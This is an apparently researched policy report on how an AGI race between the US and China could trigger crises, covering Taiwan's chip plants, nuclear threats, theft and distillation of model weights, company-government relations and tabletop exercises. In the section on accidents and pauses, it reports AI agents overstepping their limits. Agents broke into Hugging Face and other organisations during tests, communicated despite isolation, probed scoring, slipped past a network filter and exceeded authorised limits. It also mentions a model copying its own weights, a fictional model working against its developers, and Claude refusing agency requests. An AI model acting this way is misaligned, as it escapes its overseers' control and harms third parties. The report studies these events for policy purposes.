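China could damage American AI without attacking the United States by disabling TSMC's chip plants in Taiwan. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including most of Nvidia's AI chips, and the bulk of its production is still on the island. American export controls already limit which chips China can buy, so losing the plants would probably hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones.

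*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a set of RAND scenarios by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, includes one in which Beijing acts because it fears American dominance. That fear is a preventive motive, and it could add to Beijing's existing reasons to seek control of Taiwan.

An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft describes a Chinese quarantine or blockade of Taiwan as an alternative to invasion. This could stop chip exports without destroying the plants, and would leave Washington to decide whether to fire first. But neither a blockade nor the destruction of the plants would quickly stop an intelligence explosion, because chips already in American data centres would keep running and the loop Chan and colleagues describe relies on better software. If Beijing wanted to use Taiwan to slow American AI, it would therefore have more reason to act years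 before the feared breakthrough than in the last few weeks.

A race to AGI could also weaken one proposed deterrent. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip plants if China invaded, so that China would gain less from conquest. If China's aim were to deprive American companies of chips, destroying the plants would achieve that aim.

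### Nuclear threats

A war over Taiwan could turn nuclear even if neither government planned it. *Reconsidering Attacks on Mainland China*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, warns that doubts about whether the United States would use nuclear weapons over Taiwan could make an attack more tempting to Beijing. If Chinese leaders acted on those doubts and the war went badly for either side, the losing government could make a nuclear threat to prove its resolve. In the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, senior American commanders argued that they might have to use nuclear weapons against mainland China to defend Taiwan's outlying islands, although President Eisenhower wanted to begin with conventional ones. A shortage of conventional weapons would increase the risk of nuclear escalation. According to Responsible Statecraft, six weeks of bombing Iran in 2026 left the Pentagon short of munitions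 it would need in a war with China.

Fear of an intelligence explosion would also give a losing side a reason to escalate early. In most wars, that side can hope to hold out until conditions improve, but if it believes its rival will soon have far better AI, it expects its position to get worse every month. Delaney expects that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, so the weaker side would probably still have nuclear forces to threaten its rival with.

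In August 1969, after border clashes with China, which already had nuclear weapons, a Soviet diplomat hinted at an attack by asking an American official how Washington would react if Moscow struck China's nuclear installations. That October, Chinese leaders dispersed from Beijing and put their forces on alert. China agreed to border talks but kept its nuclear programme. A government that used nuclear threats to stop a rival's AI research would be demanding a much larger concession than talks and would have trouble checking whether the rival had complied.

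## Stolen model weights as a cause of crisis

A government that fears falling behind could steal its rival's model instead of attacking the project that made it. The theft would leave the rival's project undamaged, but could start a crisis if the rival found out.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a model's weights are an attractive target. They combine the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into training the model, and anyone who wants to reproduce it without stealing the weights needs all three. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which is the network's design before training, and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million, while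 RAND estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Nobody would monitor how the thief used the model or enforce its original restrictions.

The weights alone do not show how to train the next model. That depends on the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights. These are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A thief would also lack the staff who built the model, and might have to rewrite software to run it on different chips.

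Computing power is probably the greatest constraint on a thief that wants to keep up. Chan and colleagues' growth formula implies that once AI does all the research, a state with the same software as the leader but half the computing power would improve it at 38% of the leader's speed. With a sixteenth of the computing power, IFP's estimate of China's position, the figure is 2%. Both figures use the average λ of 1.40, and if λ is only 0.7, they rise to 62% and 14%. A stolen model could be dangerous even then if it were already good at hacking or weapons research.

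The following invented timeline shows how theft can erase a lead without making the two sides equally fast. It measures progress in months of work at today's pace. The follower starts seven months behind a leader that has just tripled its pace with its newest model. The follower steals that model, takes a month to get it running, and then advances half as fast as the leader. Without the theft, the follower would have continued at today's pace.

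| Months after the theft | Leader's progress | Thief's progress | Gap | Gap without the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| 6 | 25 | 14.5 | 10.5 | 19 |

The gap disappears on the first day but returns to seven months in less than four months. To stay level, the thief would have to steal again from a victim that had probably improved its security.

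### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including password cracking, bribery and armed break-ins. It estimated how feasible each method would be for five kinds of attacker, then defined five security levels according to which kind of attacker each level should stop. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, summarises these levels.

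| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies on routine operations | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Years |

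Companies do not publish their level on this scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, estimated that most frontier laboratories were between levels 2 and 3 and a few were starting on level 4. According to SecurityWeek, RAND considered it infeasible in 2024 to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. A first standard for level 5, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026, but it only describes what a company would have to build.

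Dean expects that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to take a company from security level 3 to level 5, so a government that started during a 12-week crisis would finish too late. Companies may not start early enough on their own. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model, so they have too little incentive to pay for protection.

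Dean defines reaching a security level as having a 95% chance of stopping a theft attempt by the relevant attacker. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds would still be about 40%.

Algorithmic insights are even harder to protect than weights. Dean assumes that the most valuable secrets from a month's research might fit into ten kilobytes, while the weights take up terabytes. An employee can remember an idea and repeat it to someone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight, but protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings and travel restrictions, which would disrupt research.

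### The record to late 2026

By late 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a foreign state had stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of RAND's experts said that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

RAND counts one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models, citing incidents involving Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases the source was apparently someone with authorised access, not a foreign intelligence service.

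The best-known prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026, an American jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying confidential documents about Google's AI chips and computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. He began copying them in May 2022, and Google did not discover his Chinese business activities until December 2023. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a television in the executives' meeting room, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Neither case involved stolen weights.

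Security researchers have also shown that the companies' ordinary systems are vulnerable. In July 2026, three people from the firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code in less than 72 hours, spending under $3,000 on AI services. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes the operation as part of security testing. In October, Infobae reported that the start-up Cathedral had entered Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts and internal messages about its most advanced models. Anthropic said nobody had reached its code or weights, and accused Cathedral, which sells cybersecurity, of exaggerating the national security implications.

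These break-ins do not show that a state could steal the weights, which companies guard more closely. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect internal messages and code to contain algorithmic insights, so a thief could learn useful methods without accessing a model.

### Copying through outputs

Most American accusations against Chinese AI companies concern distillation, or training on a rival model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI made a similar complaint to Congress about DeepSeek that month. Distillation is also a normal way for companies to make cheaper versions of their own models. Computer Weekly notes that the American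 companies have themselves been accused of training on other people's work without permission.

The American government took up the complaint in April, when a memo from Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities mainly based in China (TechRadar, *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'*). The government planned to share intelligence with companies, develop joint defences and explore action against those responsible (The Decoder, *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*). Three American security agencies issued their own warning in September (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). That month, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies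 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

Distillation can become easier if a company makes a mistake. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model produces before it answers, from one model to another. Even so, distillation gives the copier only training material. The copier still has to train a model, which may match the original on some tests and fall short elsewhere.

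Distillation also requires access to the model, usually through a public service, so it is of little use for copying a model that a company keeps for internal research. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that theft of these internal models is the greater danger. In an intelligence explosion, the leader's advantage would probably come from those models.

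Officials and journalists often say a model was "stolen" whether a rival copied its weights or trained another model to imitate its outputs. A head of government who hears that China has "stolen" a model needs to ask which happened, because China may have an exact copy of a secret system that can do AI research or only an imperfect imitation of a product that anyone could buy.

### From detection to response

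Investigators would first have to establish what the intruder took. An intruder who had read a company's messages might have learned a few methods, but one who had copied the weights would have the whole model. Copying would leave the original intact, so the company's only evidence might be its access records and unusual network traffic. Dean expects the American government to discover a theft of weights within a month. By then, the thief in the timeline above would already be running the model, and no response could bring the copy back.

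It can also be hard to tell who stole the weights. Sophisticated methods are weaker evidence of a state's involvement than they used to be, because Hacktron and Cathedral show how much small teams can do with AI tools. The thief could be a criminal group, a commercial rival or an employee, or an AI system might have copied its own weights. Identifying the thief would not show who has the model now, since a criminal could have sold it to a government.

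Governments usually treat espionage as hostile but tolerable. In 2015, after Chinese hackers took the personal records of about 22 million people from the American government's personnel office, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that one had to "kind of salute" them. Later that year, the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage, but the agreement did not cover spying for national security. Stealing a frontier model fits both categories, because the model is a company's most valuable product and possibly a military asset. The United States would also find it awkward to call the theft of an American model an act of war if it had followed CNAS's advice to prepare to steal Chinese AGI.

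The victim's government could then respond in several ways:

- Prosecution is the least escalatory, but it is slow and works best against people within reach. American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and none has stood trial.
- Sanctions could include tighter controls on chips. These would target the computing power a thief needs to keep up, but would not affect chips it already had.
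- Sabotage could interrupt the thief's work, at the risk of retaliation.
- Faster development would restore the lead without attacking anyone, but it would leave less time for safety testing and increase the rival's fear.

A government could combine these, and would probably improve security whatever else it did.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by forecasters who drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, traces events from such a theft to a standoff. In the story, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain. China's leaders think they may get only one chance to steal a model, so they must decide whether to steal the current one or wait for a better one that may be too well protected.

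AI 2027 describes a fictional scenario in which China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of algorithmic research at the US company OpenBrain, in February 2027. A monitoring system detects the transfer the same morning, and the signs of a state operation are unmistakable. The US president adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, a Chinese AI company. The attacks do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power to one isolated site. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

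By August, DeepCent has improved the stolen model but is two months behind OpenBrain and progressing half as fast, mainly because it has half the computing power. Washington asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Chinese officials consider another theft or action against Taiwan. They also seek an arms control treaty, without success. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Some want to stop using it, but others object that a pause could let China take the lead.

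The scenario makes Washington's investigation unusually easy, with the theft detected within hours and no doubt about the culprit. If detecting the theft or identifying the thief took months, the president might hesitate to retaliate, or blame the wrong country. The scenario is more useful on what happens after the theft, because its six-month gap resembles recent estimates of the real one, and its account of how a shortage of computing power limits the thief fits the growth formula. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* also has China steal Agent-2, but it comes from the same group, so it is not independent evidence that such a theft is likely.

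### Whether theft calms a rival or provokes one

Theft might prevent a war by reassuring the state that is behind. Suppose the declining state in the earlier bargaining example could steal its rival's model, so that the rival's chance of winning a war would rise to only 50% instead of 90%. Even if the state were certain that the warning was true, waiting would be worth 6.2 and attacking 6, so it would not attack. Players in exercises who want to acquire the rival's model may be reasoning similarly.

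The timeline suggests that this reassurance might not last. As the leader pulled ahead again, the thief would become fearful again, and would now know from its own copy what such models could do. Repeated theft might keep the gap small, but each attempt would risk discovery.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that China could use the stolen weights of an automated AI researcher to start its own intelligence explosion and, by taking fewer precautions, reach superintelligence first. He also thinks the United States might need to slow down for about six months at a critical point to make its systems safe, which it could do with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one.

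His argument about safety margins holds even if the thief never overtakes the leader, because the fear of being overtaken could be enough to prevent a pause. Whether theft would also give the leader a reason to attack depends largely on computing power. A leader that expects to pull ahead again can wait, but one that expects the thief to overtake it becomes the declining state and has the preventive motive that the thief had before.

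Soviet atomic espionage is the closest precedent for the theft of model weights. In January 1950, the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed that he had passed American bomb secrets to Moscow. Britain imprisoned him and the United States prosecuted other members of the spy ring, but neither country attacked the Soviet Union, which had already tested a bomb. In March, President Truman approved an urgent programme to build the hydrogen bomb, amid fears that Fuchs had given the Soviets a head start on that weapon too.

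The American accusations of distillation have not caused a military crisis either. According to CNAS, the prospects for talks on AI improved after Trump and Xi met in May, the month after Kratsios's memo. However, the theft of an unreleased model's weights would be a much more serious loss, and the victim might discover the theft when it already feared an attack.

An undetected theft would provoke nobody, but it could leave the victim falsely confident of its lead. A government that believed it was six months ahead might make demands it would never make of an equal, and the thief would know it could refuse them.

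## AI companies as actors in a crisis between states

Theories of preventive war treat each country as a single decision-maker. In the United States, however, private companies hold the most capable models, employ the people who build them and usually know about a breakthrough before the government does. They can announce or conceal a breakthrough, and pause or speed up their research, without asking the president.

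The government therefore depends on what companies choose to tell it. In December 2026, American security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. Governments have long guarded code-breaking as one of their most valuable secrets, but here, as far as the public record shows, companies made the discoveries and then informed the state.

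Other events of 2026 show how companies could affect a crisis between states, though none was a crisis between the United States and China.

### Company claims that look like state policy

A rival state may attribute a company's achievements to that company's government. The London laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Afterwards, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the laboratory's abilities to American state power. Patell and Guest cite this as evidence that rivals could overestimate how close American companies are to their government. The mistake is easier to make because some ties are real. In 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

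An American company that announced it had automated AI research might be trying to impress investors, but Beijing could take the announcement as a sign that Washington was about to gain a decisive advantage. A denial by the US government might not help, because Chinese leaders would have to believe both that the government was honest and that it knew what the company was doing.

Official language could add to the confusion. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A foreign analyst searching American documents for signs of a superintelligence project will now find the term in routine paperwork about ordinary software.

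### Accidents that look like attacks

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

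Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, and the company traced it to its own agents nine days after it began. In the earlier example of a 12-week crisis, the leader had four weeks left to decide and respond, so nine days would have taken about a third of that time.

Some accidents take months to come to light. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of which dated back to April. AI agents also reached Australian and American government systems in 2026. These incidents caused no military confrontation, but they involved only the companies' own country and its allies. A Chinese ministry would be much more suspicious if it found an American company's agents in its network.

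In a crisis, a government has more reason to think such an intrusion is deliberate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government thinks that in an ordinary month there is a 6% chance that a rival's AI company will break into its networks by accident and a 2% chance that the company will do so on the rival's orders. If the government then finds the company's agents in its networks, there is a 25% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. In a crisis, the government might raise the 2% to 20%. The chance that the intrusion was deliberate would then be 77%, even if accidents were no more likely than before. If companies were also rushing and accidents became twice as likely, it would still be 63%.

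The rival could say that the agents had acted on their own, but a government that had ordered the attack would offer the same excuse. The public record of accidents makes this excuse more believable, whether or not it is true. Washington and Beijing could pass on such explanations through the AI safety channel that Trump and China's President Xi agreed in September to set up (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). But an American official could use it to explain an accident only after the company had discovered what happened and told the government.

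Since October, the US government has tried to shorten that delay. Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The force has told AI laboratories to report incidents (Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026)). But laboratories can't report incidents they haven't detected, and OpenAI needed a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to identify its own agents.

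### Pauses that a government cannot promise

Companies slowed their own work several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. In its report, OpenAI attributed the pause to an agent that had slipped past a network filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

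These pauses show that companies can stop valuable work quickly when they see a reason to, but the companies decided what to stop and for how long. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the latest frontier model by early December. Outsiders could also misread a pause. A Chinese analyst might see it as a safety measure, a technical failure or cover for moving the work into a secret government project.

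Suppose an American president promises Beijing a three-month pause that depends on five companies complying voluntarily. If each has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five do is only 59%. But their decisions would affect one another. A company that suspected a competitor of continuing would be more tempted to continue too, while one that saw the others stop would have less to lose by stopping. Even if every company complied, Beijing would need some way to verify this before it could rely on the promise.

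The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main agreement between the American government and its AI companies, does not solve this problem. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The controls are also meant to stop models from hacking other systems.

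The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

On 3 December, the companies and the government set dates for some of the work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. These steps could prevent some accidents, but they would be less help to a president who had promised a pause, because no company has agreed to stop training at the government's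 request and the auditors report to company boards.

Companies are also working on the problem themselves. In a second essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out what legislation should include, and Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. According to thezvi, OpenAI has published how well its base models predict text over time and proposed this as a measure of progress. If several companies published this measure, governments could compare how fast they are progressing. But OpenAI calculates the figure itself, and a model that predicts text better is not necessarily closer to automating research.

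Trump and Xi have so far found it easier to agree about military uses of AI than about regulating it. After they met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump also said they would create joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, a Polish report. But around the time of the meeting he rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Both leaders can carry out a promise about military decisions because they command their militaries, but an American president who made a similar promise about AI research would depend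 on the companies to keep it.

### Requests for protection and refusals

A company that fears theft or sabotage may ask its government for help, as a company that claims to have reached AGI does in a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). If the government refused, the company's model could be left vulnerable to theft. But if the government sent soldiers to guard the data centre or intelligence officers to work inside the company, a rival state would have good reason to treat the company as part of the state. Protection that began before a crisis would alarm the rival less, because it would not start at the same time as a feared breakthrough.

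A company may also refuse what its government wants, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the Pentagon that began with its 2025 contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). Talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws.

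Two courts then reached opposite results. In August, a judge in California struck down one of the orders and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other order by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the first order concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law behind the second covers "any person". The appeals court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic had hostile intentions.

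The government's evidence is relevant to how an AI company might behave in a crisis. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals cited in the case.

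An AI company's refusal to cooperate during a crisis could restrain a government or weaken its defences. If a leader ordered a sabotage operation that depended on a company's model, the company's objection might give her time to reconsider. If the same model was protecting military networks, a refusal could leave them exposed. A rival that knew about the dispute might also be more willing to take risks because it expected the government to hesitate.

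The case was still open in late 2026. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

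### What Washington can order

Excluding Anthropic from defence contracts punished the company but gave the government no control over its research. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, goes further by allowing the president to make companies fill defence orders before others, to allocate materials, services and facilities, and to demand information about industry. President Biden used this last power in a 2023 executive order that required reports from companies training very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

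In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its restrictions on Claude. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by threatening both to label the company a security risk and to treat Claude as essential to national security. Lawyers would probably dispute an order under the act, because the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a model without the usual restrictions might count as a new product.

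| Power | Possible use in a crisis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Obtain models or computing power before other customers | Designed to get products, not to stop research |
| Allocation of facilities | Take data centres away from a training run | Untested for this purpose |
| Demands for information | Learn what companies are training | Companies need time to report and may not understand their own results |
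| Exclusion from defence contracts | Punish a company that refuses | Leaves its research untouched |
| Export controls | Keep chips and technology from a rival | Do not slow work at home |

None of these is an explicit power to order a company to stop training a model. A president could try anyway and let the courts decide later. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so, but the government held the mills for most of that time. A similar order to an AI company might therefore last through much of a 12-week crisis. Officials could lock a data centre, but they could not easily run the research inside it without the cooperation of the company's staff.

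The appeals court's ruling may give the government more leverage in negotiations. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A company with large defence contracts would then have a strong reason to comply, while one that earned most of its money elsewhere could afford to refuse.

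A rival may also find it hard to tell which American announcements will become policy. TVN24 reports that in November Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, but admitted he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers.

### Beijing and its companies

The Chinese government can give its companies orders with much less risk that a court will stop it. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and many large companies have Communist Party committees. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, soon after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. If Xi promised a pause in AI training, he could probably make the leading companies comply.

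The Chinese government's control over its AI companies does not guarantee that it knows what they are doing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require many companies to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. The rules exempt research that companies do not release, so they might not cover a model used only to automate a company's own research. Officials could demand access if they knew what to ask for, but a company might exaggerate its progress to win state support or hide a failure to avoid losing it. A pause also would not recall the model weights that Chinese companies have already published.

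These differences could mislead both governments. Chinese leaders who are used to obedient companies may assume that an American company's agents would not enter a Chinese network without Washington's approval. American officials may assume that Beijing directs everything its companies do, and reject a truthful Chinese explanation of an accident. The Anthropic dispute gives Beijing public evidence that American companies do not always follow orders. That makes an American claim of an accident easier to believe, but also gives Beijing reason to doubt that Washington could make them pause.

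## What human exercises of AGI crises have found

Hundreds of people, including officials, analysts and AI researchers, have taken part in tabletop exercises that simulate an AGI crisis between the United States and China, or something close to it. They played presidential advisers, entire governments and AI companies. The organisers have published little about how often players chose force, but more about what players disagreed over. Those disagreements help to show which beliefs led players towards force, a race or an agreement.

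### Two Moonshots

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario is the closest to a crisis in which one government hears that another is about to reach AGI. The players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on security. In the first turn, they learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a crash programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company has passed a performance threshold that it claims is AGI and asks the government for direct support. Predd and colleagues summarise six runs.

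Two Moonshots is part of RAND's Infinite Potential series. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the series' format in their report on another scenario, Robot Insurgency. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing. An expert briefs them, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. The players compare options from their imaginary staffs and recommend one to the president. A player acting as secretary of state, for example, should represent the department's interests but need not imitate anyone who has held the job. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like today's. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts then look for the judgements that decided it.

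RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' advice in the first does not change what happens in the second. Nobody plays China.

In each turn of Two Moonshots, the players had to judge a technical claim before they could decide much else, first whether China could reach AGI in 12 months and later whether the American company had reached it. AI data centres cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so the whole Chinese budget would pay for at most four gigawatts, and China might not be able to build them or find enough advanced chips within a year. But a breakthrough in algorithms could make the deadline realistic without new data centres.

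The source of the claim matters too. In RAND's summary, American intelligence discovers the Chinese decision, while Girven describes China as announcing it. A government might announce an ambitious deadline for prestige, much as Khrushchev boasted about his missiles. A report of a secret decision might come from one unreliable informant. The American company also has a reason to exaggerate, because it wants help. Players wanted the government to be able to track frontier AI itself, both at home and abroad, and to settle in advance how it would work with the companies.

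They then disagreed about how dangerous it would be for China to reach AGI before an American company did. The table shows how their beliefs affected their advice.

| What a player believed | What the player tended to recommend |
|---|---|
| AGI brings a first-mover advantage | A more aggressive response, faster than normal government procedure allows |
| Falling behind China is a greater danger than AI itself | Slowing China's progress or speeding up America's |
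| AI itself is a serious danger to humanity | Giving up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China |

These are tendencies among players, and RAND's summary gives no numbers for them. But they fit the theory of preventive war, because the players argued about much the same questions that matter in Patell and Guest's model: whether AGI would be decisive, whether the rival was about to get it, and what harm the rival could do with it. The strength of each player's belief in a first-mover advantage also affected how seriously that player considered measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China less stable.

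In Abraham and colleagues' model of an AI race, a government that gives great weight to the shared danger holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. The players who worried most about AI itself resemble such a government, so an understanding with China would have needed some form of verification, and the players would have had to start arranging it well before the 12 months were up.

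Players' estimates of how much time they had depended on what they meant by AGI. For example, one player might mean a system that can do most office work, and expect years to pass before it changed the military balance. Another might mean a system that can automate AI research, and fear that only weeks remained. Both could accept the same intelligence report and still give the president opposite advice. Agreeing on a definition before the crisis would take little effort and remove part of the disagreement.

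Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted to act so quickly that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Bypassing them could save less time than the players hoped, because in the earlier example of a 12-week crisis, detection and technical assessment took far longer than deliberation. Players also wanted a way to assess quickly whether AGI gave a lasting advantage. Faster assessment could save more time without cutting out the people most likely to notice a mistake.

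Players often proposed speeding up American progress by investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also suggested giving AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. New power plants would take time and might look like ordinary industrial policy. Sharing classified data would tie the companies more closely to the state, and a rival that learned of it would have more reason to treat an AI company as a military target.

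The second turn also reverses the two countries' positions. If the American company is right, China now has to fear a sudden shift in power, and the players are advising the side that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely to attack. The published summary mentions advice to "counter China's AI progress", which could mean anything from tighter export controls to sabotage.

### Robot Insurgency

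Players in Robot Insurgency face a crisis without knowing whether China is the enemy. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players don't know who is responsible until a week later in the story, when they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

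Four groups totaling 50 people played the exercise over two months, starting in spring 2025. Only 17 of them were current or former American officials, and 11 of those were in the same group. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere made up most of the other three groups.

Every group debated who was behind the attack, and Smith and colleagues found that the answer largely determined what players wanted to do.

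| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and head off further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, together with other countries | Essential partner |

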